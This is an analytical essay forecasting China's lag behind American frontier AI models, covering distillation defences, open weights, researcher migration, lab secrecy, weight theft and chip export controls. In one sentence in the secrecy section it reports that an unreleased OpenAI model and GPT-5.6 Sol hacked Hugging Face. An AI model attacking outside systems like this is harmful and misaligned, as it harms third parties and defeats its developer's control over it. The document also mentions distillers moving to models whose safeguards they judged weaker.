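By autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both hiding their models' full reasoning and using automated filters to detect distillation. Anthropic also began charging for requests that Claude refuses, so that failed attempts cost money. It says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI says that testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to less than 1 percent. Hindustan Times reports that the measures may cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

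Both companies are evaluating their own work. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, so any campaign it missed would make the reduction look larger than it is. It also expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards.

Even a real cut of 90 percent might leave enough data to be useful. It would have left Alibaba with about 15 million exchanges, almost as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. A cut of 99 percent would have left 1.5 million, or 15 to 38 billion tokens at the lengths that Lambert assumed. That is still several times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1. Losing the reasoning may hurt distillers more than losing volume, because a model learns less from answers alone.

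Hiding a model's reasoning protects its mathematical skills from being copied better than its programming skills, because a customer who uses Claude to write software receives the code and can see which tools the model used. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese laboratories have learned most from American models in programming. Protecting one model can also lead laboratories to copy another. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. A single company's defences therefore reduce m by less than one would estimate from that company's own figures.

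The table gives the date when a Chinese model would match GPT-6 Astra at an R of 16, for the two combinations that fit the measured lag.

| Help from distillation | m starts at 4, methods improve 3-fold a year | m starts at 3, methods improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Continues unchanged | March 2027 | February 2027 |
| m falls by half | June 2027 | May 2027 |
| Ends, so that m is 1 | September 2027 | June 2027 |

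If m falls by half, the lag grows from about six months to between eight and nine, close to the nine months Tom's Hardware suggested. The last row overstates the likely delay for Astra, because Chinese developers keep the answers they have already collected and the skills their models have learned. Halving m is a reasonable assumption for a pessimistic case in early 2027. A larger cut would become more plausible if new Chinese models fell behind in programming as well as mathematics.

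### When anyone can download the model

Publishing a model's weights is the extreme case of help from another developer. Anyone who can run the model has its capability from the day of release, however little compute they have for training. If a European ministry or a criminal gang can run such a model, forecasting when it will reach a given capability level only requires estimating when some developer will publish weights at that level.

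Running the largest models is still difficult. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. A report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, describes a configuration with 64 or more AI chips, while another group's minimum is eight of Nvidia's powerful GB300s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. The four-month gap between open and closed models doesn't apply to someone with a single server, who has to wait for developers to fit the same capability into a smaller model. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so its emphasis on these limits is credible.

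Many users can rent the hardware they need if they have the money. They also need engineers who can run a model across many chips, connect it to tools and adapt it to their work. The weights don't include the training data or methods, so having them isn't enough to build the next model. Users get a later version only if the developer publishes that too.

Developers can also use open-weight models to train their own. American companies generally forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, but developers elsewhere can lawfully train on the outputs of Chinese open models. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes Western developers doing this. A coalition of mid-sized states could do the same, which would raise its m above 1, although the models it trained on would be some months behind the frontier.

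All of this depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their model weights. They have a financial reason to stop, because it is hard to earn money from a model that anyone can download. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. Developers also change their minds about publishing. Epoch AI notes that Baidu began to publish weights after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Alibaba has leaned towards keeping its models closed.

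If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the models already published would remain available, but open-weight users would fall another day behind every day until some other developer published a better one. The forecast for China itself would not change. Suppose a forecaster expects a Chinese model to match Astra in April 2027, with a 60 percent chance that its developer will publish the weights within a month. Open-weight users then have a 60 percent chance of getting that capability by May. Otherwise, they must wait for the next developer willing to publish, and if that developer is six months behind, they get it in October.

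## Estimating the effect of talent flows

Researchers know much of what published weights leave out, so where they work affects a catch-up forecast. When they move from the leader to the follower, they bring unpublished methods, which shortens d, the delay before the leader's methods reach the follower. Researchers who stay with the follower also speed up its own progress by doing original research.

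Under the lag formula, each month cut from the copying delay d shortens the lag by 0.41 months if the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, or by 0.53 months if methods improve sixfold. If returning researchers cut d from four months to two, a Chinese match for GPT-6 Astra would therefore arrive about a month sooner.

Most public data on talent are head counts, which measure neither effect well. An engineer who has just left a frontier laboratory can shorten d, but counts the same as a new graduate who has never worked in one. A shortage of chips for experiments also limits how much original work a large research staff can do. Sources disagree even on the totals. The data firm Digital Science finds more active AI researchers in China than in America, Britain and Europe combined, according to The Economist. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts more AI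 talent in the United States than in any other country.

### Where top researchers train and work

The longest series covers authors at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. The think tank MacroPolo began it with a random sample of 175 papers from 2019, with 675 authors. Its 2022 sample had 186 papers and 867 authors, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, continues the series. All three editions treat the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin.

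| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Took first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese graduates who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2025 sample is not random. It includes only the 10,280 of 25,677 authors whose undergraduate and graduate histories Carnegie could trace in full, according to Segye Ilbo's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*. But The Economist got a similar result from a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with 37 percent of authors in Chinese organisations and 32 percent in American ones.

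Carnegie also reports a "balance of talent flows" of 30 to 1 in America's favour. This ratio compares the number of people with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States with the number of people with American first degrees who work in China. Someone who studied in Beijing, took a doctorate in Pittsburgh and went home counts as a Chinese graduate working in China, like someone who never left. The ratio therefore does not measure return migration, which is the flow most likely to shorten d.

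Publishing a NeurIPS paper does not show that a researcher can build a frontier model. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while many of America's best researchers work in laboratories that publish little. Google employed more of the sampled NeurIPS authors than any other institution in 2022 but ranked seventh in 2025, behind four universities in Asia and two in America. Its researchers may have left, or they may have published less.

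### Who returns to China

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from Chinese institutions and worked or studied at American ones. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the true return rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent.

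Other evidence suggests that returning to China has become more common. The Economist found that 12 percent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2019, and 28 percent by 2025. This doesn't contradict Sheehan and Zhuang, who left out anyone who had already returned by 2019. Recruiters counted more than 30 senior researchers who moved from the United States to China in the year to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026). Recruiters profit from such moves, so their count is only a rough guide.

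Thirty people would be less than 1 percent of the 4,174 China-based authors in Carnegie's sample, but they may matter more for d than all the others. One of them is Wu Yonghui, a former vice president of research at Google who helped develop its Gemini models. He now heads research for ByteDance's AI arm, according to Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*.

The Hoover Institution at Stanford has studied the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek using the author lists of its seven main papers. The June 2026 update of the study covers 356 people. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5 percent, have spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 have had an American affiliation, and most of them are now in China. In the 2025 edition, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston reported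 that 63 percent of the contributors with American ties had spent only one year in the United States.

These figures contradict the claim in Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* that people who never left China are building its frontier AI. The Economist makes a narrower claim, that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek-R1 held a foreign degree. That could still be true, because a researcher who spends a year visiting a foreign institution gains an affiliation there but not a degree.

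Hoover's "Key Team" consists of the 31 people who contributed to all seven DeepSeek papers. There were also 31 in the 2025 edition, when DeepSeek had published only five of the papers, so they are presumably the same people. DeepSeek therefore seems to have kept its core staff until at least April 2026, although author lists can include people who have since left.

A researcher who spends a year at an American university learns research skills, but not how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models. The 80 affiliations are therefore weak evidence that d is short. They are better evidence about original research, since DeepSeek came within months of the frontier with a staff that had mostly trained in China.

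### Travel, visa and hiring rules

Both governments have made it harder for researchers to move. The United States restricts visas for some Chinese graduate students and has raised the cost of the H-1B work visa. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year.

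In October 2025, China introduced the K visa, which lets science and technology professionals work there without a sponsor, according to the think tank ICAS. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that it has had little success so far in attracting foreigners. China also wants to keep the experts it has. Under rules due to take effect on 15 September 2026, AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek will need government approval to travel abroad, according to Channel 24's *Ведущие китайские инженеры в области ИИ больше не могут выезжать за границу*, which cites Bloomberg.

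These rules can push d and original research in opposite directions. American visa limits keep more Chinese graduates in China, where they add to its research, but fewer of them gain experience in America to bring home later. Chinese travel limits stop experienced staff from leaving for American employers. But they also cut off informal conversations at conferences, and they may deter Chinese researchers abroad from returning, for fear that they couldn't leave again. Li Yaqi, who studies both countries' AI sectors at a Singapore institute, said in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that "the tacit layer", meaning know-how that nobody writes down, stops moving.

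Student visas change the supply of experienced researchers only after several years, so they matter little for a forecast about 2027. Travel and hiring restrictions can lengthen d within months.

### Does compute limit the value of talent?

The AI Futures Project argues that even a large Chinese advantage in talent would not make up for a shortage of chips, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, AI systems as productive as the best human researchers enlarge the research force 1,000-fold but speed up progress only 25-fold. The group writes that on that scale, a two- to fourfold Chinese talent advantage "barely even registers". It adds that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour.

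A simple calculation can test this. Suppose that the speed at which a follower improves its methods, relative to the leader, is

T^α × C^(1 − α),

where T is its research force and C its compute for experiments, both relative to the leader's. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. A 1,000-fold rise in T gives a 25-fold speed-up if α is ln 25 / ln 1,000, or about 0.47. OpenAI's budget implies a lower value. In a model of this kind, a company that spends its money well divides it in proportion to the exponents, so labour's share of one-seventh gives an α of about 0.14.

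| Source of α | Twice the researchers, equal compute | Four times the researchers, equal compute | Four times the researchers, 1/16 of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's model (0.47) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.43 |
| OpenAI's spending (0.14) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.11 |

With equal compute, the speed-ups of 1.4 and 1.9 would be substantial. If the leader's methods improve threefold a year, they would cut the follower's lag by 1.9 to 4.4 months every year. But compute is not equal, and a follower with one-sixteenth of the leader's compute would improve its methods less than half as fast, even with four times as many researchers. The AI Futures Project's conclusion holds because of China's shortage of chips, and the comparison with a 1,000-fold increase adds little support.

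The 25-fold figure comes from the group's own model, and nobody has measured it. A constant α may also underestimate the effect of small increases in staff, because a shortage of compute should matter most when the research force is very large. On the other hand, the group assumed a two- to fourfold advantage only for the sake of argument, and Carnegie's sample has only 1.2 times as many researchers in China as in the United States.

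If Chinese laboratories invent methods more slowly than American ones, they can keep up only by adopting American methods. Forecasters should therefore pay more attention to the few people who move between laboratories than to the thousands who graduate each year.

### Whether a few people matter most

Averages could mislead if a few researchers matter far more than everyone else. Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who returned to China, two founded companies and two took leading roles at large technology firms. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, whose company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which immediately cut the Chinese lag by 2.7 months. Yang's own contribution was at most that large, because Moonshot has many other researchers who might otherwise have worked for its Chinese rivals. Employers also behave as if individuals matter. Mint reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg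 offered pay packages of $100 million in 2025.

The AI Futures Project's model partly addresses this objection because it already assumes that every added researcher is as good as the best humans, and compute still limits progress to a 25-fold gain. If exceptional people matter most, the leader probably has more of them. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. The gap may be narrowing for senior people, since some Chinese companies now let recruiters match or exceed Silicon Valley pay.

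The model's answer is less reliable for founders and research leaders because it assumes that people join a research effort that already works, while someone like Yang can create a new laboratory. A leader who knows which experiments to skip also saves compute, which limits everyone else. Nobody can predict what such a person will do next, so a forecaster should widen the range of dates without changing the central estimate.

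For Astra, changes in talent flows could move the forecast date by a month or two in either direction. If d is now four months and more returning researchers halve it, the date moves about a month earlier. If restrictions double d to eight months, the date moves 1.6 to 2.1 months later. The estimate needs no separate adjustment for China's existing researchers, because the measured lag already includes the effect of their work.

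### Could mid-sized states call their researchers home?

Talent is central to the Oxford proposal that mid-sized states pool their compute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. It suggests that these states could "call home" leading researchers by offering an inspiring vision, enough resources and an ethical approach.

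The number 87 includes both people who already work in those countries and people who left, and only those who left could return. It also relies on citations, which are a poor measure of frontier skill. The median citation count of DeepSeek's 31 core authors rose from about 700 to 1,200 in a year, partly because other researchers quickly cited the company's 2025 papers, while an engineer who runs training at a closed laboratory may publish nothing for years. Rankings also differ widely. Another global top 100, described by Zhang (2025), had only 20 researchers based in the United States.

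A second mistake is to infer willingness to move from nationality. Only ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers moved to China in six years, although China had a booming AI industry. If all 87 of the Oxford group's researchers worked in the United States, about nine would return home in six years at the same rate. A new coalition would have less to offer them than China did until it had a large cluster of chips running. However, Epoch AI notes that researchers have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral.

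The coalition would start with many researchers. In Carnegie's sample, 1,776 work in Europe, Britain, South Korea and Singapore, about half as many as in the United States. The coalition would mainly lack people who have trained a frontier model, so a forecaster should look for signed contracts with such people and give little weight to where they were born.

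## Allowing for secrecy in closed laboratories

Secrecy affects a catch-up forecast in three ways. Leaders have models that outsiders can't test, so comparisons of released models understate their lead. Leaders' methods also take longer to reach followers, which raises d, although researchers who change jobs take private methods with them. And a follower can keep a strong model to itself, so it may be closer to the frontier than its released models suggest.

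### How far ahead unreleased models are

Companies use the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini internally for months before releasing them, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Exact dates are scarce, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave it only to selected partners. The public got a model of this class on 10 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it describes as one configuration of a newer model (Anthropic, 2026). The three and a half months between first internal use and public release slightly overstate Anthropic's hidden lead, because the version that staff used in February was unfinished.

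The record for GPT-6 Astra is less complete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the controls on internal use but gives no starting date. The model existed by 7 August, four weeks before its release, when Axios published *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also had at least one other strong unreleased model that summer, which outsiders learned about because it attacked another company. MacRumors (2026) reports that in July this "more capable pre-release model", which was not Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol together hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

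Only some release delays add to a developer's hidden lead. The lead grows when a finished model waits for release, because the developer can train the next one in the meantime. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra came out "a certain number of weeks" late. For two of those weeks, however, OpenAI had stopped some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. OpenAI was already working on these successors when Astra reached its first customers six days later.

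If a forecaster knows how long each side holds its models, correcting the public lag is simple:

true lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time.

Suppose the public lag between a leader and a follower is six months. If the leader holds its models for three and a half months before release and the follower holds its models for one and a half, the true lag is eight months. The public lag would be accurate if both held their models equally long.

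The ChinaTalk article on pacing adds two months for unreleased American models. This personal estimate assumes that Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out. They have a reason to, since the lead among Chinese developers changed hands several times in 2026 and a company that waited could find its model out of date. But nobody can work out how long Moonshot held Kimi K3 before release without knowing when its staff began using it. Two months is a sensible central allowance, with a range of one to three.

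Whether to allow for secrecy depends on whether a forecast counts unreleased models. The Astra question counts only released models, so adding two months to its date would be an error. A forecast of when a Chinese laboratory will match whatever OpenAI has in private should include the allowance. Similarly, the 11-month gap that scaling01 projects between Mythos Preview and a Chinese match grows to more than 12 months if counted from the model's first internal use.

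### How GPT-3 spread

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities in 2022, is the most detailed history of other developers catching up with a model. It examines nine models, including GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI published in May 2020. Cottier also consulted about 30 experts.

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, within seven months. Outside researchers had to wait 23 months for a comparable model whose weights they could request, Meta's OPT-175B. It was about 2 percent less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, which was just close enough for Cottier to count it as a replication.

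| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute cost including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost estimates are rough, and the $49 million figure could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. Much of the fall in cost came from newer Nvidia chips, which were up to six times as efficient.

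Cottier concluded that the main obstacle for followers was limited access to compute, followed by a shortage of people who could train large models. A larger budget could partly make up for less skill. With about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven laboratories had the staff and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, a team could afford more mistakes, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

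Secrecy about methods explains little of the 23-month lag, because the developers of all the models Cottier studied published their architectures and training settings. He estimated that knowing the settings saved a follower about 8 percent of the compute. OpenAI did keep its training code private, which he thought delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, by about two months. The GPT-3 case is therefore a poor guide to how long a follower needs when the leader publishes almost nothing.

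According to the study, the strongest followers, DeepMind and Google, already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but didn't know how useful it would be or how predictably larger models would improve. They learned both from GPT-3's success, and Cottier ranked publicity about the model as the biggest accelerator of its spread, ahead of donated compute and free training software. He estimated that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have taken six months to discover either a model as capable or the scaling laws behind it, with a range of one to 18 months.

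Developers can also gain time by publishing late. Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. He warned that all his cases came from one kind of AI and that many of his figures could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Cottier's predictions about openness

Cottier also forecast how publishing habits would change, so his reasoning can be compared with later events.

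| Prediction from 2022 | His confidence | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The top three developers will publish less on average | 70% | Correct |
| Google will openly publish fewer of its best language models | 65% | Correct |
| For five years, some developer will stay within a year of the frontier and deliberately spread its capabilities | 70% | Correct so far |

OpenAI's own documents show that it has become more secretive. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and training settings, but the data and training section of the Astra system card gives neither. Google keeps its leading Gemini models closed. But by Epoch AI's generous measure, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, well within Cottier's one-year limit.

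The developers that publish open models have changed. Meta was the obvious candidate in 2022, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of open models in July 2024. Epoch AI reports that Meta later moved towards closed models, then said it would eventually offer open versions. Chinese companies have since taken its place. A forecaster can reasonably expect some developer to keep publishing open models, but should be much less sure about any particular company.

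### Faster copying of AlphaFold 2 and o1

In two later cases, followers reconstructed methods that the leader had not fully disclosed. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a system similar to DeepMind's protein-shape predictor, AlphaFold 2, within seven months. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not its exact architecture or training techniques, which DeepMind published the same day RoseTTAFold came out. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much compute.

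Several laboratories followed OpenAI's o1 within months, including DeepSeek, which released R1 after four months. Epoch AI also repeats an unconfirmed rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

These followers were probably faster than Meta because they mainly lacked knowledge, and an announcement supplied an important part of it. A laboratory that knows a method works can put its staff and chips into reconstructing it. But knowing that GPT-3 worked didn't give anyone the compute to train a copy. The standards for a match also differ, since RoseTTAFold counted despite falling well short of the original, whereas OPT-175B had to come within 2 percent.

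None of these intervals directly measures d. They begin when the leader announces a result, but d begins when the leader starts using the method. They also end with a finished model, so they include training time as well as the time needed to work out the method. If OpenAI had used the methods behind o1 for three months before announcing it, and DeepSeek then needed two months to work them out, d would have been five months, even though R1 came out four months after the announcement.

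### What a delay in methods adds to the lag

In the lag formula, a delay of d adds a·d / (k + a). If methods improve threefold a year, a is ln 3, or about 1.10. With k at 1.61 and d at six months, the extra lag is

6 × 1.10 / (1.61 + 1.10) ≈ 2.4 months.

The result is less than six months because secrecy withholds only the leader's methods. The follower's compute keeps growing in the meantime.

| Delay in methods, d | Added lag if methods improve 3-fold a year | Added lag if methods improve 6-fold a year |
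|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.8 months | 1.1 months |
| 4 months | 1.6 months | 2.1 months |
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 3.2 months |
| 12 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |

The unaided dates for matching Astra are for d = 0. With a six-month delay, the date moves from September to November 2027 if methods improve threefold a year, and from June to October 2027 if they improve sixfold.

As with talent, a forecast that starts from the measured lag should exclude these months, and its date would change only if d changed.

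The measured lag also limits how large d can be. Suppose that d and the lag are both six months. The follower then has the methods that the leader had six months ago, so it also needs the equivalent of the leader's compute at that time. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, its compute six months ago was its present compute divided by √5 (about 2.2). To make up the difference, distillation would have to multiply the follower's compute by 7.2 if R is 16, or by 4.5 if R is 10. Both figures are above the range of 2 to 4 that the evidence on distillation supports.

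If m is at most 4, d can be no more than about two months at an R of 16, or about five months at an R of 10. Two to four months is a reasonable central assumption for d, and six months is a high case. Cottier's estimate of six months fits the high case because it describes a leader that publishes nothing, not even that its model works.

### Signs of a hidden follower

Gopher is also the best example of a follower hiding its progress. DeepMind had the model in December 2020 but did not publish its paper until December 2021. For that year, anyone relying on publications would have thought DeepMind was still behind OpenAI's GPT-3.

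A hidden project at today's frontier would have to be much larger, so it would leave more traces. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips would draw 150 megawatts. Outsiders could notice the chip purchases, the new power lines or the buildings.

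Forecasters could look for a lab's chips in the wrong country. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If so, a count of the chips inside China would not have included the ones used to train it.

Hiring is a weaker sign of a secret project, because the core team can be small. GPT-3's core team had 25 people, and recruiting that many would hardly stand out at a large company. A developer that stops publishing may be hiding progress, but it may also have a failed model, a shortage of chips or a new commercial strategy. Silence is the strongest evidence of a secret project when the developer used to publish regularly and is also buying large amounts of chips or power.

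A short calculation shows how little a lack of evidence may prove. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that a Chinese developer already has a private model at Astra's level, and thinks that outsiders would notice such a project half the time. If nobody notices anything, the chance falls only to 5.3 percent:

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 0.053.

The chance stays at 8.2 percent if outsiders would notice only one such project in five, but falls to about 1 percent if they would notice nine in ten. Forecasts therefore need a separate estimate of the chance of detection, which should be lower for projects that rent chips at several foreign sites.

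Even so, a hidden Chinese project faces the same compute shortage as a public one, so a forecaster should expect a private lead of weeks or a few months over released Chinese models, unless there is evidence that the state has gathered several companies' chips in one place. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses full nationalisation as one of three scenarios for Chinese AI. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers whether Beijing would license, lock down or freely allow a model with Mythos-level cyber capabilities. If Beijing chose a lockdown, a Chinese developer could match Astra without releasing the model, and the Astra question would stay unresolved even though the capability that worries defence officials already existed.

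### Ideas, outputs and weights

Secrecy works differently for a laboratory's ideas, outputs and weights, but forecasters often treat a laboratory as either open or closed and assume that a closed one protects everything equally well.

| What the leader protects | How it usually gets out | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Announcements, papers, conversations, departing staff | d falls, often within months |
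| Outputs | Customers query the model | m rises while access lasts |
| Weights | Theft, if the developer doesn't publish them | The lag drops to almost zero at once |

A lab can restrict access to a model while disclosing what it can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic limited access to selected partners, which kept most of the world from copying the model's outputs, and it did not publish the weights. But it announced that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Every competitor then knew that this was achievable, the kind of information DeepMind and Google had lacked before GPT-3.

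Stolen weights would change a forecast more abruptly than any leaked idea. Cottier left theft out of his study because it did not seem to have contributed to the spread of GPT-3-like models. The incentive to steal weights has grown since then, and OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights. Unreleased models are especially attractive targets because a thief would have a better model than anyone could buy.

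Someone who stole a model would still need chips to run it, but far fewer than it took to develop. Rethink Priorities estimated that the compute for the largest practical use of a GPT-3-like model would cost about 20 percent as much as developing one, with a range of 10 to 68 percent.

The effect of a theft would also fade. The lag would start growing again immediately, because the thief couldn't learn from the weights how to train the next model. If the thief's own models had been six months behind, they would reach the stolen model's level after about six months, and the lag would be about six months again. It might be somewhat shorter, since the thief could train its own models on the stolen model's outputs without filters or usage limits.

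Theft should therefore be a separate scenario with its own probability, because averaging it into the main forecast hides it. A 5 percent chance of a capability arriving six months early moves the average by only nine days, to a date that matches neither outcome. Theft should hardly affect the Astra date, because a stolen model would count only if a Chinese developer released it, and a thief has little reason to reveal the theft.

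## Testing the assumption of stable geopolitics

Most forecasts of when a Chinese model will match an American one assume, without saying so, that export policy will stay as it is, Taiwan's factories will keep making chips, the United States and China will remain at peace, and American laboratories will keep working at full speed. Elon Musk's June 2026 forecast that a Chinese rival to Claude Fable 5 would arrive in early 2027 depended on all four assumptions. Five months later, Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad, and Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* now expects China's usual six-month lag to change.

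A forecaster can give a probability to a type of event without knowing what will trigger it. The new rule followed a scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive briefly lost his post, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Hardly anyone could have predicted that trigger, but a rule of this kind was foreseeable in June. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill to close the same loophole, according to a footnote in Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026).

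### Writing the conditions down

A conditional forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a deadline, and the date an actor is expected to reach a capability if it does. A forecaster might write, "There is a 20 percent chance that Washington suspends the rental rule by the end of January 2027. If it does, a Chinese model will match GPT-6 Astra in March." If Washington keeps the rule, only the 20 percent can be scored.

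The deadline matters because a blockade of Taiwan in 2028, for example, could not delay a match that came in April 2027. The branches also must not overlap, so that their probabilities add up to 100 percent. A war would both stop Taiwan's chip shipments and end American chip sales to China, so it should appear once, as a war, and not again under export policy.

### Tighter policy

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that if the United States and its allies acted soon, they might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It argues that Chinese laboratories have the talent, energy and data they need but are short of chips, and that they stay close to the frontier only by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. If governments closed these routes, the shortage would hold back Chinese models. In Anthropic's view, the lead would then grow, because more compute also helps laboratories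 develop better methods, increasingly with their own models doing part of the research.

The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, governments have closed the loopholes, and China will not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the loopholes remain open, and China is a few months behind.

Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but the range can be checked with the lag formula. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, an unaided follower is 12 months behind when R is 15 and 24 months behind when R is 225. The paper cites three compute ratios, all far below 225.

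| Ratio cited by Anthropic | R | Unaided lag if methods improve 3-fold a year | Unaided lag if methods improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American to Chinese compute after tighter controls | 11 | 10.6 months | 8.5 months |
| Nvidia's output to Huawei's, 2026 | 25 | 14.3 months | 11.4 months |
| Nvidia's output to Huawei's, 2027 | 50 | 17.3 months | 13.8 months |

The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore reasonable for a China that has lost nearly all outside help. A chip shortage alone would not produce the upper end. An R of 50 would give about 22 months if American methods also took a full year to reach China, but current evidence suggests a delay of two to four months. For years, R will also stay below the ratio of new production because of the foreign chips China already owns.

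Anthropic gives no probability that governments will do everything it asks. Its claim requires them to stop smuggling, restrict foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking tools and deter distillation. If each had a 70 percent chance of success and the four were independent, the chance that all four succeed would be 24 percent. A government that is serious about one is probably serious about the others, so the real chance should be higher, but still well short of certainty.

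Rhodium Group raised similar doubts in February 2025, when it listed five "loaded assumptions" in American AI policy, including that chip controls would throttle Chinese chip production. The US government had made American toolmakers withdraw their engineers from China's advanced chip plants, but Japan and the Netherlands refused to stop their own companies from servicing machines already installed there. Those companies argued that Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work. SMIC had also reportedly raised the share of usable chips on its Huawei AI production line from 20 to 40 percent in a year. Doubling that share doubles output from the same number of wafers, which would take 3.1 months off the lag of an actor that used only its own chips.

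Rhodium Group also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had "an apparent business interest" in holding back foreign challengers, whose cheap open models push down prices. Meta's interest was different because cheap open models hurt its closed rivals, and it lobbied against limits on publishing model weights. Forecasters should expect closed developers to overestimate what controls can achieve.

The new rental rule and the laboratories' defences against distillation have since given Anthropic part of what it wanted. According to Institute for Progress figures in Mint, rented chips supply nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Losing every rented chip would add 1.3 months to China's lag at the slower rate of algorithmic progress. Losing the smuggled chips too would add 2.7 months in total. The United States would also have to end most distillation to lengthen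 the lag from the present six months to 12.

The effect will differ between companies. The president of Tencent has told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models will slow, and Alibaba's chief executive thinks his company's shortage of computing power could worsen over two years. Both companies are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Start-ups such as Moonshot have no other business to support them and must keep releasing models to raise money, so the same rule could stop them from competing.

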